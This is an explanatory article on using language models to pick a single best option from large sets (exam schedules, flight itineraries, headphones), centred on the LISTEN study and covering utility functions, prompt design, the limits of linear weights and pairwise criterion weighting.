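# Using a language model to pick the best option from a large set, and how well its picks match the user's preferences

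## The problem of picking one item from many

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer requests in ordinary language. It can be used to choose on someone's behalf. The user describes in a few sentences what they want from a flight, a pair of headphones or a timetable, software fetches hundreds or thousands of candidates, and the model's answers determine which one the user gets. In this role the model is called a preference oracle, because it judges items as the user would, so the user doesn't have to judge every one. The terms used to describe this task are older than language models and come mostly from economics and from operations research, the branch of mathematics that deals with planning and scheduling.

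*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye et al., 2025) states the task formally. A set S = {s₁, …, s_N} contains N items, each with d attributes. An attribute may be a number (a price), a category (an airline) or free text (a product description). The user supplies one utterance, which describes in their own words what they want. The software may call the model only a limited number of times, because every call takes time and costs money. It must then return the one item, s\*, that best satisfies the preferences in the utterance. The paper's system, LISTEN, does this either by having the model propose weights for a scoring formula or by having it pick winners from small groups of items.

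The limit on calls would hardly matter if one call could handle the whole list. Some lists are too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, but accuracy starts to fall well before that point. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of open models on multiple-choice tasks with between 5 and 160 candidates and exactly one right answer. Accuracy fell as the list grew, across tasks and model families, and kept falling in further tests with up to 640 candidates. Much of the difficulty seems to come from comparing the candidates, and not from the length of the prompt alone. Adding irrelevant text without changing the candidates did not reduce Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions, and reduced it by at most 8.5 percentage points on a set of medical ones. With long lists, the models favoured candidates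 near the top, and a right answer further down became less and less likely to displace an early favourite. Choosing a flight has no single right answer in this sense, so the result applies only by analogy, but it is a good reason not to trust a model's pick from 900 itineraries pasted into one prompt.

### Three flights

Consider a traveller with three flights to choose from.

| Flight | Price | Duration |
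|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 6 hours |
| B | $260 | 4 hours |
| C | $300 | 3 hours |

All three are Pareto-optimal. An item is Pareto-optimal when no other item is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A is the cheapest, C is the fastest, and B is faster than A and cheaper than C. A fourth flight at $270 and 5 hours would not be Pareto-optimal, since B is both cheaper and faster. A traveller who cares only about price and time could discard it without knowing anything more about their tastes.

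To get from three flights to one, the traveller needs an exchange rate between money and time. A utility function supplies it: it is a rule that gives every item one number, so that a preferred item gets a higher number. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results:

u(s) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

For the flights, let the weight on price be −1 and the weight on hours be −v, where v is what an hour is worth to the traveller in dollars. Then A scores −200 − 6v, B scores −260 − 4v and C scores −300 − 3v. Moving from A to B saves two hours for $60, or $30 an hour. Moving from B to C saves one more hour for $40. So A scores highest when an hour is worth less than $30, B when it is worth between $30 and $40, and C when it is worth more than $40. The margins can be small. At $35 an hour, the scores are −410, −400 and −405, so B is ahead of C by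 the equivalent of $5.

The number v is also a willingness to pay, which is the most a person would pay for an item or an improvement, here one hour less in transit. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) uses utility functions in dollars, where the utility of an offer is what the item is worth to the person minus its price. Suppose the traveller who values an hour at $35 would pay at most $340 for a four-hour flight. Then B at $260 leaves them $80 better off, compared with $75 for C and $70 for A, which is the same order as before.

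At exactly $30 an hour the traveller is indifferent between A and B, and either is a correct pick. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) allows for such ties. It defines a preference ordering as rational if it can compare any two items (completeness) and if liking x at least as well as y, and y at least as well as z, means liking x at least as well as z (transitivity). A model's choices are partially aligned with the user's preferences if they never go against a strict preference, and fully aligned if they also respect the ties. Software that has to return one item needs only partial alignment, because the user loses nothing when the model picks one of two items they like equally.

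A hard constraint is a requirement that an item must meet, whatever its other merits. If the traveller can spend at most $280, C is ruled out, and a person whose hour is worth $100 would then choose B. Without the price limit, nobody would choose B, whatever their hour was worth. Real requests mix hard constraints with preferences that can be traded off. In one of LISTEN's flight problems, the user will not pay more than $400 per ticket, which is a constraint, and slightly dislikes Newark airport, which is a preference that a better flight could outweigh.

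When price and duration are the only attributes, removing the items that are not Pareto-optimal clears most of a long list. This stops working as attributes are added, because an item survives if it beats each other item on at least one attribute. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the standard estimate that, for n items with d independent random attributes, the expected number of Pareto-optimal items approaches (ln n)^(d−1)/(d−1)! as n grows. For 1,000 items the formula gives about 7 with two attributes, 24 with three and 95 with five, though it underestimates the count at this size. They also prove that once d passes roughly 2.885 ln n, the probability that any item can be removed approaches zero as n grows. For 4,938 items, that threshold is about 25 attributes. Attributes in real data are rarely independent, so these figures show a trend but do not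 predict the count for a particular catalogue.

### Why people struggle, and what they used before

Large sets do not always cause choice overload, which can mean regret, lower satisfaction or putting the decision off. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) pooled earlier experiments and found that overload is more likely when the task is difficult, the set is complex, the person is unsure of their preferences, or they want to spend little effort. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that overload also increases with the number of dimensions on which the options differ. Remedies such as shortlisting may save time without improving the choice. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people rate film posters and later choose from sets of 6 to 24 of them, which are much smaller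 than a page of flight results. They measured how far each choice fell short of the poster in the set that the person had rated highest. In the shortlisting experiment, which had 28 participants, the shortfall grew with the size of the set. Building sets around posters that participants had already bookmarked cut the average decision time from 6.3 seconds to 5.5 but did not change the shortfall.

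Before LLMs, a person with a long list could filter and sort it by hand or plot one attribute against another, but this becomes unworkable beyond a few attributes. Software could also estimate a user's utility function by asking them to compare pairs of options, which took a good deal of their time. Multi-objective optimisation searches for solutions that do well on several measures at once. It produces good candidates and eliminates bad ones, but it usually returns a set of options rather than a single one. *Final Exam Scheduling at Bucknell University* (2025) describes a typical case, in which optimisation models produce a portfolio of improved schedules for the university registrar, and somebody still has to choose one.

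### LISTEN's four test sets

LISTEN's largest test problem comes from such a situation, the scheduling of final exams at Cornell University. *Cornell University Uses Integer Programming to Optimize Final Exam Scheduling* (Ye, Jovine and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that assign around 500 exams to about 20 time slots for more than 15,000 students. The programs minimise a weighted sum of "bad events", such as a student having two exams at once or three in a row. Different methods and settings produce different compromises. For spring 2024, one schedule had no direct clashes and 2,474 cases of a student with two exams within 24 hours, while another had 6 clashes and 2,236 such cases. The registrar picks the schedule to publish from a group of good ones. For LISTEN, Jovine and colleagues generated 4,938 Pareto-optimal schedules, each with thirteen attributes, a few of which are sums of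 others.

The remaining problems are closer to everyday shopping. A student flying from Chicago to New York has 903 itineraries to choose from, and a professor flying from Ithaca, New York, to Reston, Virginia, has 216. A college student is choosing among 77 headphone models from Amazon.

In each problem, a single decision-maker with experience of the task set the standard. This person first wrote the utterance as instructions to an assistant. The utterance for the exam problem lists priorities in order: accept at most one direct clash, minimise the dense clusters of exams that force a reschedule, reduce back-to-back exams, and break ties using the date of students' last exams and some milder measures. The decision-maker then ranked by hand the 11 to 16 items they considered most relevant. Ranking the whole set was not feasible, so 4,927 schedules in the exam problem are unranked.

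Jovine and colleagues use a score called the normalised average rank, which also covers items the expert did not rank. If the system's pick is on the expert's list of m items, its rank is its position there. If not, its rank is the average of the remaining positions, (m + 1 + N)/2, where N is the total number of items. Dividing the rank by N puts problems of different sizes on one scale, and lower is better.

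| Test set | Items (N) | Ranked (m) | Score for first place | Score for last place on the list | Score for an unlisted item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam schedules | 4,938 | 11 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.51 |
| Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.53 |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.60 |

This score is close to pass-or-fail. In the exam problem, the expert's first and eleventh choices differ in score by only 0.002, but a schedule the expert would have ranked twelfth scores 0.50, the same as the worst schedule in the set. An average of 0.25 over many runs of that problem therefore means that about half the picks were on the expert's list, but we can infer almost nothing from it about their ranks. The headphones problem is the only one where rank affects the score much. A random pick averages just over 0.5 in all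 four problems.

### What counts as a good pick

Suppose the traveller writes, "I'd like to keep the cost down, but I don't want to lose the whole day." Based on this request alone, flights A and B are both defensible picks, and someone could argue for C. Suppose the traveller then ranks the three flights B, C, A. Flight A is now the worst pick, even though it is consistent with what they wrote. A week later, they book C. The request, the ranking and the booking are each a reasonable standard for judging the model's choice, but they give different results here.

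Economists separate stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their choices show they want. The utterance is a stated preference, and the booking is a revealed one. A ranking made for researchers lies somewhere between the two, since the person compares real items but does not have to live with the result. The economics paper *How are preferences revealed* names five things that tend to make revealed preferences differ from a person's actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects are spread over time. Complexity is especially relevant here because it is why people turn to a preference oracle. Someone who gives up on page three of the search results may book the next tolerable flight mostly because they are tired.

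LISTEN's formal goal is to find the item that best satisfies the utterance, but its score measures agreement with the decision-maker's ranking. These two standards can favor different items even when no model is involved. When Jovine and colleagues gave the same utterances to other people, many of those people's top choices were missing from the decision-maker's list. LISTEN's data don't include later bookings or purchases.

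A model's answers can also be perfectly consistent with one another and meet none of these standards. If it values every traveller's time at $20 an hour, it will always recommend A, even to a traveller whose time is worth $50 an hour and who should take C. Ford and colleagues make this distinction in their own tests, which measure whether a model's judgments are consistent but not whether they match the preferences of the person who wrote the description.

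## What the prompt tells the model

When a preference oracle judges items for a particular user, the prompt is its only source of information about that user. Jovine and colleagues run LISTEN zero-shot, without further training or examples of the user's earlier choices. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025. Both are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The LISTEN-U version of the system prompts the model for weights, and the LISTEN-T version prompts it to pick winners from small batches.

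### The five parts

Both versions use a prompt with the same five parts, normally in this order:

| Part | Exam schedules | Headphones |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | An expert university registrar | An audio equipment reviewer |
| User priorities (the utterance) | Three tiers of measures to minimise, and a limit of one direct clash | A student's description of the headphones they want |
| Attribute definitions | Eleven measures, such as "quints: 5 in a row (requires makeup)" | Fifteen attributes, such as "battery_life: measured in hours" |
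| Items | One or more schedules | One or more headphone models |
| Output format | A list of weights, or the letter of the best item | The same |

The persona is a profession, but not always the user's own. In the exam problem, the model is told to be a registrar, the person who picks the schedule. In the headphone problem, the model is told to be a reviewer, but the user is a student. A reviewer might care about the size of the audio driver, which the student explicitly dismisses in one version of the request. LISTEN's tests include the persona in every prompt, so they don't show how much it contributes.

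Small differences in how the user phrases a request can affect how well the model's picks match it. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) gave 291 shopping tasks to 22 configurations of AI agents, which are models that can search and use other tools on their own. The agents' answers complied with the budget 85% of the time when the user stated a maximum and 87% of the time when the user gave an explicit range. When the user asked to spend "around" some amount, only 49% of answers fell within the intended range. The agents often spent too little, apparently because they treated the target as a ceiling.

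An utterance can also fit the task badly. One version of the headphone request requires that "at least one recommendation" be a Sennheiser, but LISTEN returns a single item, so read literally, the request makes the brand compulsory. Under the definitions later in the prompt, the weight on brand is always zero, so the scoring formula in LISTEN-U cannot enforce the requirement. In one of the flight problems, the traveller asks for a round trip although the data cover only one-way flights, so the researchers added a line explaining that each flight is the first leg.

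The definitions explain the column names. Without one, a model could hardly infer that "avg_max" is the average slot of students' last exams. Many definitions also give a direction, such as "lower is better", and some conflict with the utterance. In the exam utterance, a "quint" is five exams in 24 hours, but in the definition it is five in a row. Cornell has three exam slots a day, so five exams in a row take up most of two days, and a student could only have five in 24 hours if some of them clashed. This mismatch does little harm, because the user wants as few quints as possible under either definition. The headphone definitions use "weight" both for ounces and for the multiplier in the utility function, which is more likely to cause confusion because the model has to produce weights.

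The two versions differ in which items the prompt includes. LISTEN-T lists a batch of candidates. LISTEN-U shows only the item that currently scores highest, and its first call shows none, so the model has to propose its first weights without having seen any flights or schedules.

The output format lets software read the answer. LISTEN-U requires weights in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and LISTEN-T requires the word "FINAL" followed by a letter. The program may be unable to use an answer in any other form, however sensible it is. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) had a model choose between two subscription offers or decline both, and counted an unreadable answer as declining both. LISTEN-T's format has no option to decline, so the model is asked to name a winner even if every schedule in a batch has more than one direct clash, which the user has ruled out.

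### Numbers, categories and free text

LISTEN shows the model each item's original values, in units such as dollars and hours, rather than the rescaled values it uses to compute scores. This lets the model judge whether a price is too high for a particular brand, but only if the definition makes clear what the number measures. In the Chicago to New York problem, two adults are travelling and the limit is $400 per ticket, but price is defined only as "cost of the flight". A $600 itinerary is within budget if that price covers both travellers, but not if it covers one. The distance to the traveller's preferred airport has no unit. Departure times appear both as a readable time and as the number of seconds since "a fixed date", which the prompt doesn't specify, so only the readable time is of much use to the model.

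Giving a model the correct total cost of each option does not guarantee that it will choose the best one. In Ning's experiment, each offer has a setup charge, a monthly fee, a rate for usage above a free allowance, and a monthly credit for customers whose usage reaches a threshold. Suppose a 12-month plan costs $30 to set up and $20 a month, plus $0.50 for each unit above 100, with a $5 credit from 150 units. A customer who uses 160 units a month pays 30 + 12 × (20 + 30 − 5) = $570. Some versions of the offers state the terms as yearly amounts or per 100 units, which adds a conversion. The model is also told what each service is worth to the customer, so the right choice can be calculated. With a calculator, the model chose an optimal offer in 84% of decisions. When the software supplied the correct total for each offer, it did so in 68.57%, even though it only had to subtract each total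 from the value of the service and compare the results. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, so the gap does not show that supplying totals is worse than providing a calculator.

Models may also infer more from a number than its definition states. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which changing a product's price changed what models assumed about details missing from the prompt, including the prices of competing products. A table with few missing details leaves the model less to guess.

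Categories can reach the model as words or as integer codes. LISTEN's flight prompts keep airline names as words. One headphone prompt uses codes, with requirements such as "type MUST BE 6 (Over-Ear)". The bracket defines only the required value, so this line doesn't show whether 5 means on-ear or in-ear. That is enough for a hard constraint, but if the user would settle for on-ear headphones, the prompt needs to define all the codes. A second headphone prompt, worded as preferences, defines none of them, so a 6 in the item list would have no stated meaning.

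A model can also mistake codes for quantities. In the same prompt, 2 means the headphones have a microphone, and 1 means their noise cancellation is active. A model that treated higher numbers as better would be right about the microphone and could be wrong about the noise cancellation. Words avoid this problem but bring in associations from training. The headphone prompts define brand as "manufacturer reputation", but no column in the data measures reputation, so the model has to infer it from what it learned in training.

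Free text can hold information that no column does, such as whether headphones stay comfortable for several hours, but the seller usually wrote it. LISTEN's definitions label the headphone descriptions "marketing text", and in one version of the utterance, the user asks for products whose descriptions highlight sound quality or comfort, which every seller has a reason to claim. Experiments with shopping agents suggest that this kind of text can change what a model picks. The MIT Media Lab built ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before an agent sees them, and used it in more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents. The experiments varied prices, ratings and persuasive messages, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* describes the resulting shifts in choice as large and predictable.

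### Removing the utterance

If the utterance conveys the user's preferences, picks should get worse without it. Jovine and colleagues tested this by comparing the full prompt with a version that kept the persona and the definitions but left out the user's priorities, running each version 40 times per problem. Their 2025 preprint reported that including the utterance never hurt. The published version reports that the effect differed between the two models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the utterance improved LISTEN-T's picks in all four problems and generally improved LISTEN-U's. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, most of the error bars with and without the utterance overlapped. Jovine and colleagues saw that model's clearest gains in LISTEN-T on the flights from Ithaca to Reston and in LISTEN-U on the headphone request worded as preferences. They suggest that a small model built for efficiency may use the extra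 text less reliably, but they could not test this with only two models.

Overlapping error bars are weak evidence that the utterance made no difference, because LISTEN's score is close to pass-or-fail. Suppose that on one of the larger problems the utterance raised the share of picks on the expert's list from 35% to 65%. Even with an improvement that big, bars extending two standard errors either way would still just overlap if there were 40 runs with the utterance and 40 without.

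The shortened prompt also reveals some of the user's preferences. Six of the eleven exam definitions carry the note "(requires makeup)", meaning an affected student must sit an exam at another time. Those six are the direct clashes and the five measures in the user's top tier. A model that took the note as a sign of seriousness could reconstruct much of the user's ranking without seeing it. The flight definitions include the distance to the customer's preferred airport, with "lower is better" beside it, but contain nothing about the $400 limit or when the traveller can leave on Friday.

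The headphone definitions contain fewer hints, so the model has to rely on general ideas about what makes a good product. Those ideas will often be right, since most people like high ratings and long battery life, but they help less with unusual tastes. The student whose request is worded as preferences likes heavier headphones, because light ones feel poorly made, and doesn't mind paying more. A model is unlikely to predict either of these tastes, which may be why the utterance helped Gemini's weights in this problem.

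Shopping agents also show what models do by default. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) analysed 427 completed runs by agents that operate software through its screens. In the 55 runs where the agents had received no preferences or values, the researchers saw them act on frugality and conformity. Discount banners also strongly influenced the agents and cut short their exploration of other options. Such defaults could produce a good pick for a thrifty user with ordinary tastes who states no preferences, but the student who is happy to pay more would do worse.

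### Changing the order of the parts

Jovine and colleagues also tested whether the order of the persona, the definitions and the priorities in the prompt matters. They tried all six orders, with 40 runs for each algorithm. The ranking of the methods that LISTEN compares stayed the same in all six.

This finding is limited because the ranking of methods can stay the same while the individual picks change, and a traveller cares about the pick. The score would also miss many changes from one item on the expert's list to another. The test moved whole blocks of text without changing their contents, so it doesn't show the effect of rewording the utterance, rearranging the priorities inside it, or listing the items in a different order.

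### When the model has to fetch the details

In LISTEN, software supplies the attributes of every item the model sees. A shopping agent often has to open product pages itself, so it also decides which attributes to compare. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of this by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. Their simulated shop, Tool-Lab, reveals product information only through separate requests, so the researchers can see which details a model looked up as well as what it chose.

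In one experiment, Wadi and Ma had eight models choose between coffee products and recorded how often the models picked the one with the lowest unit price, the price for a standard amount such as an ounce. Calculating it requires the package weight. A 12-ounce bag at $9 has a lower price than a 16-ounce bag at $11 but a higher unit price, 75 cents an ounce against about 69. Wadi and Ma varied whether the instruction asked clearly for the lowest price per weight or was vaguer, and whether each request for information was free or had a simulated cost of $10. The table gives the share of sessions in which the models chose the lowest unit price, averaged across the eight models.

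| Instruction | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 94% | 83% |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |

Charging for inspection reduced the share of sessions in which the models chose the lowest unit price by 11 percentage points when the instruction was specific and by 60 when it was vague. The 71% of sessions that ended in another choice when the instruction was vague and inspection was costly shouldn't be counted as plain mistakes, because a vague instruction doesn't clearly ask for the lowest unit price and $10 is a lot to pay for one fact about a bag of coffee. But when inspection was free, the models chose the lowest unit price in 89% of sessions with the same vague instruction, so they mostly understood it that way once they had the data. The cost changed what information they collected, and with the vague instruction they often skipped the package weight and the cents.

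Real shops don't keep dollars and cents in separate fields, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field. Nordqvist reports that even then, the models could leave out the package weight when the goal was vague and inspection was costly. The size of the effect varied between models. Commercial assistants don't face an explicit $10 charge, but each page they open takes time and computing power. A user can reduce the risk by naming the attribute that matters. Asking for "the cheapest coffee per ounce" requires the agent to look up the package weight, while "a good deal on coffee" lets the agent decide whether to do so.

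## Asking the model for weights

A linear utility function has a weight for every attribute, and few travellers could write down their own weights. In LISTEN-U, the model proposes the weights and an ordinary program uses them to score every item in the set. The model then examines the top-scoring item and revises the weights.

### The loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. The first prompt gives the model the utterance and the attribute definitions. The model returns a weight for each numerical attribute.
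2. The program rescales the numerical attributes to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by its weight, adds up the results for every item and finds the item with the highest total.
3. The next prompt shows the model its previous weights and the full description of the winning item, in the original units and with any categories and text. The model criticises the item and returns new weights.
4. The program scores the whole set again. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the calls run out.

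If w_t stands for the weights from call t, and s̃ for an item's rescaled numerical attributes, the winner after call t is the item with the largest value of

u_t(s) = w_t · s̃

Jovine and colleagues allow 25 calls, one for each set of weights. For the exam problem, the program computes 25 × 4,938 = 123,450 scores, which takes very little time. The number of calls would be the same for a million schedules.

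Suppose the first weights amount to valuing the traveller's time at $20 an hour, so flight A ranks first. The next prompt shows A's six-hour duration alongside a request not to lose the whole day, and the model raises the weight on duration. If the new weights amount to $28 an hour, A still ranks first and the model has to criticise the same flight again. At $35 an hour, B ranks first. After another increase, to $45, C would rank first.

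LISTEN-U returns whichever item wins under the last set of weights. It does not go back to an earlier winner, so a bad final revision can spoil the result. The user may also receive an item that the model was never shown. Calls 2 to 25 show the model the winners from the first 24 sets of weights, but the program picks the final item after the last call.

In the 2025 preprint, LISTEN-U's first weights for the exam problem did about as well as a random pick, but after the revisions it scored best of the four methods tested. On the flights from Chicago to New York, its score stayed close to a random pick's throughout the revisions.

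The formula includes only numbers, so free text can affect the pick only by changing the weights. Suppose the description of the top-scoring headphones mentions a stiff headband. No weight corresponds to headbands. To reject that pair, the model can only change the weights on attributes such as price or battery life until another pair wins, which also changes the score of every pair with a comfortable headband. Two pairs with identical numbers always tie, even if their descriptions differ. The model is shown at most 24 winners in 25 calls, so it never reads the descriptions of at least 53 of the 77 pairs.

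The formula can include a category such as the airline if software first turns it into numbers. In the preprint, Jovine and colleagues gave each airline its own column, with a 1 for that airline's flights and a 0 for all others. A weight on that column can then favour or penalise the airline.

### Flights that no weights can select

Some good items are out of reach however well the model chooses its weights. Replace flight B with one that still costs $260 but takes 4.5 hours:

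| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 6 hours |
| New B | $260 | 4.5 hours |
| C | $300 | 3 hours |

The new flight is Pareto-optimal, since it is faster than A and cheaper than C. If an hour is worth v dollars, the new flight beats A when 260 + 4.5v is less than 200 + 6v, so v must be above $40. It beats C when 260 + 4.5v is less than 300 + 3v, so v must be below about $27. No value of v meets both conditions. At $35 an hour, the new flight scores lowest, at −417.50, compared with −410 for A and −405 for C.

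The average of A and C explains why. It would cost $250 and take 4.5 hours, which is $10 cheaper than the new B for the same duration. A linear rule scores this average exactly halfway between A and C, so at least one of them must score at least as well as the average, and therefore better than the new B. But the average is not a flight the traveller can book. A traveller who dislikes both a $300 fare and a six-hour journey has a good reason to choose the new B, and a linear utility function in price and time cannot represent that reason.

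Other formulas can pick the new B, such as one that scores each flight by its worst attribute. On a scale where 0 is the best value among the three flights and 1 is the worst, A has a 1 for duration and C has a 1 for price. The new B has 0.6 for price and 0.5 for duration, so its worst score, 0.6, is the lowest of the three. The LISTEN preprint names non-linear and piecewise utility functions as future work.

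### Requirements and strict priorities

A hard constraint causes a similar problem. The strict version of the headphone request requires at least 30 hours of battery life. Consider three invented models and a student who wants the best-rated pair that meets this requirement:

| Model | Battery life | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| P | 29 hours | 4.8 |
| Q | 30 hours | 4.6 |
| R | 60 hours | 4.1 |

The right answer is Q. Let the score be the rating plus w times the hours of battery life. Q beats P only if w is more than 0.2. Q beats R only if R's extra 30 hours add less than 0.5 points, so w must be less than about 0.017. Again, no weight meets both conditions. Any w above 0.2 makes R's extra 30 hours worth more than six rating points, on a scale that only goes up to five.

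Filtering first solves this. The software removes every model below 30 hours and then scores the rest, giving battery life no weight if the student only needs the minimum. This eliminates P, and Q beats R on rating. A filter can also make the 4.5-hour flight win, because A and C both drop out if the traveller can spend at most $280 and refuses to fly for more than five hours. LISTEN-U has no filtering step, so it scores every item in every round, including those that break the user's rules.

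A filter needs clear rules and clear data. In the Chicago problem, the listed price might cover one traveller or both, so a $400 filter could remove every $600 itinerary by mistake. The headphone request has softer thresholds, since the student "would prefer" at least 5,000 reviews and a rating of at least 4.4. Neither a filter nor a linear rule matches that request. A filter would discard an otherwise ideal pair with 4,900 reviews, and a linear rule would treat the step from 4,900 to 5,000 reviews the same as the step from 49,900 to 50,000.

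Weights can express strict priorities if the gaps between them are wide enough. The exam utterance has nine levels of priority below the limit on direct clashes, from quints down to the number of students who have three exams in four slots. Read strictly, it means that any improvement at one level should outweigh all possible improvements at lower levels combined. Even if each weight only had to be ten times the next, the highest would be 100 million times the lowest. If a model answers with weights such as 10, 9 and 8, it loses the registrar's strict order, because a few improvements at lower levels can outweigh one at a higher level.

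### Concordance

Jovine and colleagues propose a measure called concordance for how well a linear rule suits a problem. In the published version, a program draws 10,000 sets of random weights, each weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and finds the highest-scoring item for each set. Concordance is the share of these winning items that are on the expert's ranked list.

The preprint describes a different measure. It uses 1,000 sets of weights and counts a success only when the winning item is the expert's first choice. Its expert lists for two of the problems were also longer than the published ones. These are the preprint's values for the four problems that remain in the published version:

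| Test set | Concordance | Items on the expert's list | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam schedules | 0.001 | 100 of 4,938 | 0.020 |
| Chicago to New York | 0.003 | 20 of 903 | 0.022 |
| Headphones | 0.232 | 15 of 77 | 0.195 |
| Ithaca to Reston | 0.326 | 12 of 216 | 0.056 |

How impressive these numbers are depends on what counts as a success. If only the expert's first choice counts, picking headphones at random would succeed with probability 0.013 (1 in 77), and random weights do about 18 times better. If any item on the list counts, a random pick would succeed with probability 0.195, and random weights do only slightly better.

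The description seems to have changed between the versions while the calculation stayed much the same. In the preprint, the 100 exam schedules on the list were all tied, so there was no single first choice to match. The value for the softer headphone request rose only from 0.232 to 0.244, which is within the preprint's margin of error. Accepting 15 items instead of one would normally raise it by more.

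If any listed item counts, random weights do much worse than random picks on the exam schedules and the Chicago flights, probably partly because some of the weights have the wrong sign. For example, a positive weight on direct clashes favors schedules with more of them. Each random weight has a one in two chance of having the right sign, so the chance that all d weights do is 1 in 2^d. The exam prompt defines eleven measures, all of which should be low, so only 1 set of weights in 2,048 has every sign right, or about five in 10,000. Very few of those would also have the large gaps between weights that the registrar's priorities call for. The exam problem would therefore have low concordance even if the registrar's preferences were fairly simple.

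The number of attributes can't fully explain the differences, because the two flight problems use the same attribute definitions but their values differ by a factor of about 100. The Chicago request's limits on price and departure time may account for some of the gap. A more informative measure would fix the sign of each weight first. The expert could do this in a minute by marking whether higher or lower is better for each attribute.

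The model in LISTEN-U doesn't draw its signs at random, because many of the definitions include "lower is better". This may be why concordance predicted its results poorly on the exam problem, where LISTEN-U had the preprint's best score despite the lowest concordance of all. Concordance is also of little use to a new user, who doesn't have the ranked list needed to calculate it.

A separate analysis in the preprint gives better evidence that some preferences are not linear. Jovine and colleagues fitted a linear utility function to each expert's ranking, using 10,000 simulated comparisons. Half compared two items on the expert's list, and half compared a listed item with an unlisted one. Random signs are not an issue here because the weights come from the ranking. On the Chicago flights, with Llama as the model, LISTEN-U's picks scored higher on the fitted function than LISTEN-T's, but LISTEN-U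 kept choosing flights that weren't on the expert's list. The fitted function therefore favoured flights the expert had passed over.

### The two headphone requests

Jovine and colleagues tested concordance by comparing the strict headphone request, where it was 0.055, with the softer one, where it was 0.244. LISTEN-U made better picks with the softer request, while LISTEN-T, which uses no scoring formula, picked about equally well with both.

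We would expect this result if weights can't express thresholds. LISTEN-T's steady performance also counts against the simpler explanation that the strict request is harder for any method. But the experiment is hard to interpret as a test of concordance. Concordance depends on the items' numbers and the expert's list, not on the prompt's wording, so rewriting the request could not have changed it unless the list or the data also changed. Jovine and colleagues do not explain what changed. If the student made a new ranking for each request, LISTEN-U had different instructions and was also scored against a different list. The comparison involves only one product and one pair of requests.

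### Comparing criteria in pairs

LISTEN-U asks for all the weights at once, as does *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026), which puts the question to a team of agents playing a clinic's stakeholders. The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, breaks the question into smaller ones. A person compares two criteria at a time and states how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A traveller might answer as follows:

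| | Price | Duration | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Duration | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Stops | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each entry gives the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's. If the answers were consistent, each would equal the ratio of two weights, w_i/w_j. The traveller rated price three times as important as duration, and duration three times as important as stops, which implies that price is nine times as important as stops. But the traveller answered five for that comparison, so no set of weights reproduces all three answers.

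The method settles on a compromise, the principal eigenvector of the matrix. This is the set of positive weights w for which

A w = λ_max w

where A is the matrix and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. Multiplying these weights by the matrix changes their size but not their proportions. For this traveller, they are 0.64 for price, 0.26 for duration and 0.10 for stops.

The eigenvalue also shows how far the answers conflict. With n criteria, λ_max equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. The consistency ratio is

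CR = [(λ_max − n)/(n − 1)] / RI

where RI is the average value of the expression in square brackets for random matrices of the same size. For three criteria it is 0.58. The traveller's λ_max is about 3.04, which gives a ratio of 0.03, well below the usual limit of 0.1. Had the traveller instead judged stops to be three times as important as price, and duration still three times as important as stops, the answers would go round in a circle and the ratio would be 1.15. That is worse than the average random matrix.

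The complete process also compares the items in pairs under each criterion. For 903 itineraries, that is 407,253 comparisons per criterion, so only the weighting part is practical for a large set. The final score is still a weighted sum, so if a program applies the weights directly to price and duration, the 4.5-hour flight loses again.

Grouping criteria reduces the number of comparisons the model has to make. *CritLens* (2026) uses a language model to turn a buyer's sentence, such as a request for printers for a remote team, into four to six main criteria, each with two to four more specific ones. The model compares the main criteria with one another and the specific criteria only within their group, and the program multiplies each specific criterion's weight by the weight of its main criterion. With five main criteria and three specific ones under each, this takes 25 comparisons, instead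 of the 105 needed to compare all 15 specific criteria with one another.

### Do pairwise comparisons give better weights?

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) compared several ways of getting weights from a model for judging chatbot answers against a list of yes-or-no criteria. In the paper's own method, the model picks which of two criteria matters more, but not by how much. It answers each question twice, with the criteria in both orders. If the two answers disagree, the program treats the criteria as equal. The program then calculates the principal eigenvector and asks the model to reconsider if the consistency ratio is too high.

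They measured how often the weighted score favoured the answer that a benchmark labels as better. These are averages across their six benchmarks:

| How the weights were set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0% |
| Model gives all the numbers at once | 73.2% |
| Model sorts criteria into broad levels of importance | about 74.5% |
| Model compares all the pairs in one call for each order | about 74% |
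| Model compares each pair in separate calls | 75.7% |

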